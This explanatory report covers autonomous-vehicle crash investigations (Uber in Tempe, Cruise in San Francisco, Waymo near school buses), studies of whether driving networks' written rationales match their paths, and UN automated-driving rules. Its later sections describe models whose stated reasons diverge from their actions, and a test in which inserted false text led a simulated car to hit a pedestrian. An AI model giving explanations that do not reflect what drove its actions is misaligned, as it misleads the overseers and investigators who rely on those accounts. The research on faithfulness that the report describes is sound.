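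The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and had not fully replaced these safety systems. The other factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

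### What the modular design revealed

Because Uber's system was modular, investigators could read the data its parts passed to each other. The table below compares the main findings with what they could have learned from an end-to-end network that recorded only sensor data and steering and braking commands.

| Finding | Evidence | Available from an end-to-end network's records? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was looking down | Video from inside the car | Yes |
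| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Design of the vehicle | Yes |
| Uber supervised its operators poorly | Company records and interviews | Yes |
| The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact | List of detected objects | No, only that the sensors recorded her |
| Reclassification erased her tracking history | Classifications and software design | No |
| The system expected her to stand still or follow the next lane | Predicted paths | No |
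| The system held back braking for one second | Log of planned actions and software design | Only that the car failed to brake |

The case is good evidence for the value of readable intermediate outputs, but weaker evidence that opaque networks are dangerous. Discarding the tracking history and pausing for a second were design choices that Uber's engineers could have explained before the crash. The company had enough information to see that the system could never reliably predict the path of an object whose classification kept changing.

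The classifications themselves may still be partly opaque. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, lists them but does not identify what in the lidar data made the system classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The NTSB's explanation is that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. That explains why the software did not assign her a path across the road, but it explains the "vehicle" classification less well, because the software could recognize and track pedestrians away from crosswalks. The investigators did not need to resolve this, because classifiers make mistakes and a car that remembered the object's earlier positions could have braked for it even while misclassifying it.

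### Replay and counterfactual simulation

To find out what would have prevented a crash, investigators can replay the recorded sensor data through the driving software. They can run the original version to see whether the failure can be reproduced, and a modified version to see whether the modification changes the outcome. A counterfactual simulation calculates what would have happened if something in the scene or in the car's response had been different. Replay often has to be combined with simulation because once the replayed software brakes, the car is no longer where it was in the recording, and a simulator has to calculate what the sensors would have detected next.

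Uber replayed the data from the Tempe crash through its September 2018 software. By then the company had made the system keep an object's history after reclassifying it, removed the one-second pause and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version correctly classified the woman at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before that time. This is strong evidence that the crash was avoidable with the same sensors. But the new version included other changes, so the replay does not show which ones mattered. Engineers had also had six months to improve the software with this crash in mind.

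Volvo simulated a different change, leaving its own emergency braking switched on. It tried 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The figure of 17 out of 20 may be optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

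A rough calculation from the recorded speeds can separate the effect of the one-second pause from that of the late prediction. When the pause began, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Suppose the software had started braking immediately, but still increased its braking by no more than 5 m/s³. Ignoring the slight slowing that had already begun, the SUV would have covered the 22 metres in about 1.23 seconds and lost

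½ × 5 × 1.23² ≈ 3.8 metres per second, or about 8.5 mph

It would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which in the same calculation reduces the impact speed to about 23 mph. If the software had predicted her path four seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 76 metres away at 20 metres per second, it could have stopped with steady braking of only

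20² / (2 × 76) ≈ 2.6 m/s²

That is just over a third of the maximum braking Uber allowed. The pause made the crash worse, but the failure to predict that she was crossing did much more harm.

Investigators can use these methods without interpreting any parameters. Suppose an end-to-end network had been driving in Tempe. Investigators could replay the recording, confirm that the network again failed to brake, and edit one thing at a time, such as by removing the bicycle or adding a crosswalk. If the network consistently braked for the woman alone but not for the woman with a bicycle, across many speeds and positions, the bicycle contributed to the failure. Pomerleau used the same approach when he showed ALVINN roads at many angles to find out which turns it would miss. Some newer driving networks can also generate explanations of their actions, but investigators would have to check those explanations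 with experiments like these.

Replay requires the exact software version and settings from the night of the crash, which the company usually controls. Edited sensor data must look realistic, or the network may respond to the editing. Investigators can also test only the causes they think of. Even if they found that the bicycle mattered, engineers would not know which weights to change, although they could retrain the network on more people with bicycles and run the test again.

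### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) later released two investigations, one by the engineering firm Exponent into the car's behaviour and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company had told regulators.

The woman had entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph. It stopped less than two seconds after hitting her, and within a tenth of a second of stopping it began to pull over with her underneath.

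Exponent traced this second movement to a mistake about where the car had been hit. The software located impacts using the last positions that lidar had supplied for nearby objects. Just before the collision, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact like the one recorded, the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map had mislabelled the edge, so the software did not register the position as a valid place to stop and the car drove on. It reached 7.7 mph before a mismatch in wheel speeds, caused by her body, made it stop.

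Readable records also allowed Exponent to rule out poor classification as the reason the car dragged the woman. The system had classified her only intermittently, but the collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so a correct classification would not have changed its response.

Cruise used a deep neural network to predict how people and vehicles would move. Exponent found a weakness in how the system used these predictions without having to explain the network's weights. The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path crossed the robotaxi's own, but not whether the two paths crossed each other, so it did not anticipate that the Nissan would hit her.

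Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her is disputed. According to Exponent's calculations, it would have missed her if it had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before impact, about the moment she landed in its lane, but it ordered braking only 0.25 seconds before. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a car that braked in response to the first collision would have had about two seconds to spare.

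Exponent also compared the robotaxi with a human driver, who would typically need at least 1.1 seconds to react and would probably have hit the woman too. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes the report for comparing the car sometimes with a highly capable robot and sometimes with a person. He also points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

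Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond faults, because a system can work as its engineers intended and still be inadequate for the situation. He thinks the car should have needed a remote worker's approval before moving again after hitting someone.

The woman's injuries had three possible sources: the Nissan, the robotaxi's first impact and the dragging. The police concluded that the Nissan's driver, who fled, was most at fault. That conclusion is of little use to an insurer deciding who should pay for injuries from the dragging, which happened after the robotaxi had stopped.

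A safety regulator also has to ask whether other robotaxis would behave the same way. Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. According to the recall documents published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise could identify this whole class of accidents because it knew how the collision software worked.

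### What Cruise disclosed and withheld

At 3:45 the next morning, about six hours after the crash, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had dragged the woman underneath it. By the time the company met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew, according to Quinn Emanuel's report.

Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly. NHTSA received a copy of the full video that day, and the DMV ten days later. City officials, who watched the video without interruptions, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

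The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Cruise showed journalists only a shorter video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, and kept showing that version after obtaining the full recording. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars, saying it had learned of the car's second movement from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. It found that the evidence it had reviewed by January 2024 did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. However, Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, and it did not interview any of the regulators.

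In Burrell's terms, this was secrecy. The video plainly showed the fact that the regulators lacked, and the company's engineers had worked it out overnight, so a more interpretable network would not have helped the regulators.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from the investigation. Exponent inspected the car's data frame by frame, but Cruise blacked out large parts of the published report, including the software version and much of the analysis of what the system detected, to protect confidential business information. Koopman notes that even the direction in which the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her is missing. Engineers at other companies can learn that a robotaxi mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, but the report doesn't give them enough detail to repeat the analysis.

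### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had repeated trouble with stopped school buses. In Atlanta, a car with nobody at the wheel stopped for a bus and then drove around its front, passing near children who were getting off and continuing past the extended stop arm. The incident led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it had found a software issue that contributed to incidents in which a car slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall applied to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. The starting date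 suggests that the August release introduced the problem, although Waymo may have chosen that date for another reason.

On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company had developed a suitable fix. The district said that five of them happened that month, after Waymo had announced its software changes.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*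 (2026). A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the problem did not disappear, but the fix may still have had some effect. The recalled software was on the road for about 13 weeks before 17 November 2025, and NHTSA opened its query about 51 weeks after that date. At a constant rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix, or slightly fewer allowing for school holidays. Even if the fix had halved the rate, about two thirds would have come in the later period. Changes in the size of the fleet and closer attention from school districts could also have affected the count.

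The public does not yet know what caused the later incidents, which is one of the things the query was opened to find out. The cars may have failed to detect the flashing lights, or detected them and then predicted that the bus was about to leave. A planning rule may have allowed them to proceed too soon, or a remote worker may have given wrong advice. There is no published evidence that opacity made the problem harder to fix, though it may have, and a badly written rule could produce the same behaviour.

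The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026), and was still investigating in November. NHTSA is separately examining a January crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo reported minor injuries.

Replay could help Waymo and the investigators narrow down the cause of the school-bus incidents. They could run each recording through the software from before and after the fix and see where the results differ. They could also alter the recording, for example by making the bus's lights easier to see. If the car then waited, the fault would probably lie in detecting the lights. If it drove on even though its records showed it had detected them, engineers should look at prediction and planning.

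To judge whether the fix worked across the fleet, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus and how often they drove past it, before and after 17 November. Waymo can probably estimate both from its logs. In its public summary of the query, NHTSA marked even the total number of incidents as confidential.

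## Can a driving network give the reasons for its actions?

An end-to-end driving system does not have to produce a list of detected objects like the one that helped investigators explain the Uber crash in Tempe. Engineers can still change part of a scene and replay it, but they cannot test perception or prediction separately.

Designers accept this loss partly because a list of objects leaves out details. If the list gives each pedestrian's position and speed but not which way she is looking, the planning module cannot take her gaze into account. End-to-end training adjusts the whole network at once, so a detail like that can influence the path if it helps to predict what human drivers did. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip company NVIDIA, reports that the industry increasingly favours end-to-end designs. The paper also describes these designs as fragile in rare and dangerous situations.

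Some end-to-end networks, such as the 2023 research system UniAD, also output a list of detected objects and their predicted movements. This helps engineers, but it is weaker evidence of why the car acted than Uber's list. Uber's planning module depended on what the perception module passed to it. In a single network, the planning part may draw on internal activity that never appears in the list, and a pedestrian who is on the list could have no effect on the path.

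Vision-language-action models output a path together with a written rationale. LINGO-1 (2023), from the British company Wayve, only commented on driving, while LINGO-2 (2024) also controlled the car. Waymo's research model EMMA writes a four-part rationale before its path (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, *VLADriveBench*, 2026). NVIDIA promotes its Alpamayo models partly by saying that step-by-step reasoning makes driving easier to explain.

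Companies publish less about the software in their cars than about their research models. In December 2025, Waymo described one large trained model with a fast part that fuses sensor data and a slower vision-language part that handles unusual scenes. The model also outputs objects and road layout, and separate software checks the planned path. Tesla has described a single network that turns camera images into controls and can also produce readable outputs. Both designs fall between Uber's separate modules and ALVINN's direct mapping. Outsiders cannot run either system, so independent tests of driving rationales mostly use models with public parameters, especially Alpamayo.

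### Attention maps and human explanations

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Jinkyu Kim and John Canny trained a network to steer using attention, which scales each image region's contribution by a weight. The weights can be displayed as a map over the image, but a region can have a large weight and still make no difference to the steering. Kim and Canny therefore removed the highlighted regions one at a time and kept only those whose removal changed the prediction. The resulting maps were simpler, and the remaining regions included many things that human drivers watch, such as lane markings and other cars.

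A map of the image regions a driving network attends to can show that the car ahead mattered, but not whether the network was following it or preparing to overtake. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim et al., 2018) introduced BDD-X, a collection of driving videos in which people described what the car did and why, covering about 26,000 actions. The researchers trained a text generator on these descriptions and encouraged it to attend to the same image regions as the driving network.

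The people who wrote the explanations had watched the videos but had not driven the cars, so they were guessing at the drivers' reasons. Recent training data has the same weakness. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) works out what the car did in a recorded drive, then prompts several vision-language models for the reason and keeps the one with the most agreement among them. When Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's newest model, labels recordings, its input includes by default the path that the car went on to take. Such labels can still be right, since the reason for stopping at a red light, for example, is usually clear. But they train a network to write what an observer would consider a good reason, regardless of what produced the network's own path.

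### Causal confusion

A network can also learn the wrong reason for an action and still make almost no errors in training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to imitate a driver from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road.

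Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, the driver brakes for three seconds, and the brake light on the dashboard goes on and off one frame late. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong for only two frames, the first one of the braking and the first one after it. But a network that follows this rule never brakes when it drives by itself, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The network would drive better with the dashboard covered, even though it would have less information.

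The car's recent speed can mislead a network in the same way, since a car that has been slowing for half a second usually keeps slowing. De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in video games by showing the player's previous move on the screen. To correct it, they trained a network that could act on different combinations of possible causes. They then chose among the combinations by letting the network play, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the combinations led to different actions.

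A written rationale might not reveal the problem. Drivers often brake when a pedestrian is crossing, so a network trained on human explanations could learn to write "slowing for the pedestrian" even when it was responding to the light.

### From camera frames to a path

Alpamayo-R1 goes from camera images to a rationale and a path in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns recent frames from several cameras into tokens. It divides an image of 448 by 280 pixels into small patches and combines them into 160 tokens. The model also receives the car's recent motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction.
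2. A language model called Cosmos-Reason reads all of this and writes a rationale, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. The training examples state a driving decision and its causes, such as stopping because a light is red. The decisions come from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering.
3. A second network, the action expert, turns random noise into 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply to turn.
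4. Standard equations of motion convert these numbers into positions. A car travelling at 10 m/s with an acceleration of −2 m/s² slows to 9.8 m/s in a tenth of a second and moves 0.99 metres.

The action expert learns the third step from mixtures of noise and correct values. If the correct acceleration is −2 and the noise is +1, the network has to learn the difference, −3. The mixture halfway between them is −0.5, and adding half of −3 to it gives −2. When the model drives, it doesn't have the correct value, so it estimates the difference from the information it has about the scene.

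According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert has access to the language model's stored activity for the images, the motion history, the instruction and the rationale. The path can therefore depend on the rationale, but it doesn't have to, because the same information about the road is available directly.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Further training with rewards improved the consistency between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37%. Producing a plan took 99 milliseconds.

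NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super on 1 June. It has 34 billion parameters, and carmakers can use it to train smaller models that run in a car. NVIDIA reports that, on 1,434 difficult recordings, the best of six sampled paths had an average error of 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds, compared with 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5. On a benchmark of driving reasoning, the new model scored 0.433, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502. The path and the reasoning get separate scores, so a model could do well on both even if its rationale did not influence its path.

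### Consistent and causal rationales

Suppose a network writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, and the car slows. The rationale is consistent, because the path does what the text describes, but this doesn't show whether the text or the pedestrian affected the path. If the text helped slow the car, replacing it with "the road is clear" should make the car go faster. Erasing the pedestrian from the images should have the same effect if she was the cause. A crash investigator mainly wants to know whether the car slowed because of her. The rationale could be right about that even if the network never used the text to choose the path.

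Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, show why consistency cannot establish that the text had an effect. They divide a rationale into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and check five links:

- from the scene to the description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the decision
- from the decision to the path
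- from the justification to the path

Each link scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and the overall score is the product of the five. Every link would hold for a network that worked through these stages in order, but every link could also hold for one that computed its path straight from the images and wrote a matching text. The two networks would produce identical outputs, so only an experiment that changed the text could distinguish them.

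### Does the path match the rationale?

Consistency is still worth checking, because a rationale that contradicts the path cannot explain it. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 rationales, each with its planned path, from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations reconstructed from real drives. They judged 50 of the rationales unreliable, mostly because the text described something the cameras did not show. One cited a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable rationales, 26 did not match the path, which left 74 of the 150 both reliable and consistent. They chose the scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving may be better. Rationales for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those for lane changes in only 16 of 42.

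The mismatches seem to matter for safety. Seven of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result for the same model in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. When Alpamayo 1.5's output text stated that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce. The path of AutoVLA, a model from another group, ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

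That comparison is probably unfair to Alpamayo. Manalu and colleagues checked whether the path ended to the left or right of where the car was pointing at the start. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up on the right. Alpamayo's text also often describes a small "nudge" around an obstacle, and the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they built an automatic checker. Measuring the path against the lane instead of raw positions raised the checker's F1 score, which combines missed mismatches and false alarms, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. The figure of 26 mismatches in 100 is more believable because people judged those cases while they could see the road.

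### Does changing the rationale change the path?

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber replaced the rationales of several models in CARLA, a driving simulator. ORION, which was trained on CARLA data, had seemed the most faithful because its statements about speed matched its actions 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers took a rationale that ORION had generated before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road.

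| Text given to ORION | Steps at which it planned a shorter distance | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own braking rationale | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected ORION's path, though apparently not through its meaning. ORION's rationales and actions agreed mainly because both depended on the same images.

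Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement, partly because it continued to generate text about slowing after the car had almost stopped. But the meaning of its rationale clearly affected the driving. When the road was empty and the researchers inserted text about a car in the way, the car travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. They also placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the false text. It hit a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four trials, but the false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

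Alpamayo had not trained on images from CARLA, so it may have relied on the text more than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real roads and found smaller effects. For each change of meaning, they measured how much further it moved the path than a harmless rewording did. For Alpamayo 1.5, changes of meaning moved the path 14–19% as far as blanking out the cameras did. AutoVLA and ORION responded much more to deleting the text or replacing it with dots than to changing its meaning.

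Manalu and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and action weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo's strong. They disagree partly because they use different standards. A car can barely drive without cameras, so an effect a fifth as large as that of removing them is still considerable. The most effective edit moved the end of the path about 2.1 metres further than a rewording did. Many of the edits also contradicted what the cameras showed, and a good driver should not swerve into a truck because a sentence says it is on the other side. Both studies found that the text had more influence on Alpamayo 1.5 than on Alpamayo-R1, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to additional training with rewards.

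By contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that replacing Alpamayo 1.5's rationales with contradictory ones did not change its path at all. But they tried this on only one scene, which is weak evidence compared with the hundreds of scenes in the study by Manalu and colleagues. Their main experiment asked 13 models what was influencing the car and what would happen if the scene were different. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the models' paths (r = −0.1), but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, while a general model with the same kind of language backbone got 71%. Training a model to drive may have made it worse at explaining driving, although the test also counted answers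 in the wrong format as errors.

### Does the named object matter?

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object mentioned in a rationale, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new rationales never mentioned the missing object, so the text does respond to the images. But the new path did not always match the new rationale. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's rationale changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed nearly the same.

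This test may miss some of an object's influence because the researchers left the record of the car's recent motion unchanged. If the car was already braking for the truck, the network could keep braking because of that record, for the reason de Haan and colleagues identified. A better test would start the edit several seconds earlier, in a simulator where the car's motion can change too.

Foutter and colleagues did the reverse and added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote an appropriate rationale for 17% of them and planned an appropriate path for 15%, but both were appropriate and connected in fewer than 5%. In one case it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. A model the researchers had trained with rewards for consistency reached 7.6%. They describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's result, but the difference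 is about five scenes against three. The better evidence for their training method comes from about 20,000 ordinary recordings made in Germany. All five links held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, and path accuracy was only slightly lower.

### Does producing both together guarantee faithfulness?

Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, recommend producing the action and the rationale in the same pass through the network, which they say "eliminates potential mismatches" between them. This avoids one problem with post-hoc methods, since the explanation cannot come from an outdated version of the network. But they report no test of whether it eliminates mismatches in general, and their design allows them. One internal token controls steering and speed, while another starts the text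 of the rationale. A separate collision detector can also overrule the steering after the network has explained it.

The experiments on ORION and Alpamayo show that the claim does not hold in general. Both models produce their text and path together, yet the text does not always match the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which the path does not depend on the text and the two share only visual features.

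*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (2026), by Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, describes a network that reverses this order. It first chooses among four actions, then passes its choice to a part that selects from 21 reasons. Knowing the action should help that part avoid absurd pairs, such as turning left because there is no lane on the left. But because the network selects the reason after choosing the action, that selection cannot have caused the action, even if the reason correctly names what did.

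The path would have to depend on the rationale if the network computed the path from the rationale's text alone, without the images. Foutter and colleagues use this arrangement as their theoretical ideal. Driving that way would be hard, because a sentence such as "nudge left around the truck" does not give the exact width of the gap. Errors in the text would also directly affect the steering. For example, the car hit the simulated pedestrian near the kerb because its rationale actually influenced its path.

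### Passengers and safety drivers

Studies of passengers mostly measure trust and comfort, and use explanations that researchers wrote in advance. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du and colleagues had 32 people ride in a driving simulator. Explanations given before the car acted were associated with more trust in the car and a stronger preference for it. The study found no difference in anxiety or mental workload, though a small effect would be hard to detect with so few people.

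Wrong explanations can have the opposite effect. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues found that 232 participants rated a car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though it drove exactly the same way. If a third of a real system's rationales were unreliable, as in the sample that Yu and colleagues collected, showing them all to passengers might well reduce trust. That loss of trust could be reasonable, but it would give a carmaker an incentive to show only vague or carefully selected reasons.

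A person who may have to take over the driving needs different information. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues put 64 drivers in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "car is braking", drove poorly. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "obstacle ahead". They drove most safely when they heard both, but liked this least, perhaps because it was too much to take in.

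These messages were only a few words long. At a normal 150 or so words a minute, a ten-word rationale takes four seconds to hear, and Uber's car in Tempe hit the pedestrian 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. A safety driver also couldn't follow Alpamayo-R1's reasoning while watching the road, because the model can produce a new plan about ten times a second, and Nguyen and colleagues saw Alpamayo's reasoning switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next.

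Software could read the rationales instead and warn the driver when one does not match the path. Yu and colleagues built a checker that caught most of the unsafe mismatches in their sample but also raised many false alarms. It cannot catch a dangerous path that the rationale describes accurately. They have not tested it with drivers, who might soon learn to ignore its warnings.

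## What do vehicle rules and liability law require?

The main vehicle rules make companies record what a car did, report crashes, argue that the car is safe, or do some combination of these. They do not require a driving network to give reasons for its actions the way Alpamayo does, although a regulator could require this. After a crash, lawyers use the records these rules require, and a new EU law on defective products helps injured people who cannot explain how a product failed.

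### Two sets of UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. They cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over when the conditions change. They do not cover driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control.

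The two sets of rules have similar technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm article, explains that Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. In countries that apply it, an authority must approve each vehicle type before sale, and the other participating countries recognize that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into law.

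Despite the vote in June, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The agreement's parties have six months from 30 July 2026, the date of the notice from the United Nations (2026), to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so by the end of January 2027, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. It will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation from that day.

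Traditional vehicle rules often set a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the new rules depend less on such tests than on the company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The safety management system is the company's procedures for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and controlling software changes. Once the cars are on the road, the company must notify the authorities of critical events, follow up with short-term reports and periodically report broader trends.

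### Arguing that a car is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The company can use simulations, track tests and road drives as evidence, and the authority can order more tests.

In a safety case, a company might claim that its car will avoid a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk at night. Suppose the network passes all 3,000 simulated crossings in a test. If it failed once in 1,000 crossings on average, it would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The company can therefore argue with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

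This calculation doesn't require interpreting any parameters, but it holds only for crossings like those in the simulation. ALVINN would have passed any number of tests on roads with grass along the left side. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation emphasized whether companies understand the limits of their simulators. That helps with unrealistic simulations, but not with situations nobody thought to simulate.

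A company with a modular driving system can also use the system's design to argue that it is safe. A safety case for Uber's car in Tempe would have needed a claim that the software could predict the path of someone crossing the road. A reviewer who asked how it did so might have found, without running any tests, that it erased an object's history each time it reclassified the object. An end-to-end network has no such step to inspect, so its safety case has to rely more on test results. This is probably the greatest practical disadvantage of opacity under these rules, though they contain no penalty for it.

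The comparison with a human driver is also hard to apply, as the dispute between Exponent and Koopman over the Cruise crash showed. The American consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) argues in comments to the US government that the comparison cannot be enforced without objective criteria. Draft UN guidance from July leaves much of this to companies, which should explain how they determined what a competent and careful driver would do.

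The British government has found further gaps in Regulation No. 185. In a paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it points out that the regulation sets some requirements without providing for their assessment, and includes some assessments that correspond to no requirement. Another British paper discusses approving a driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeated assessments when several carmakers buy the same system, but the supplier might withhold information from them.

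Monitoring cars in use can reveal risks missing from the safety case, especially if it covers near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. But the dataset comes from a study of human drivers, and a robotaxi might fail in ways that following distance doesn't detect, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

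### What the recorder stores

The UN rules also require a data recorder, which they call a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, link its contents to two purposes, monitoring how safely the cars perform and investigating incidents. The drafts and guidance cover four kinds of data:

- **System state.** The recorder stores the time at which the driving system starts or stops, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or responds to a problem by falling back to a safer state, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*.
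- **Movement and sensors.** Around a triggering event such as a collision, it stores a continuous series of data on the vehicle's motion, along with sensor information.
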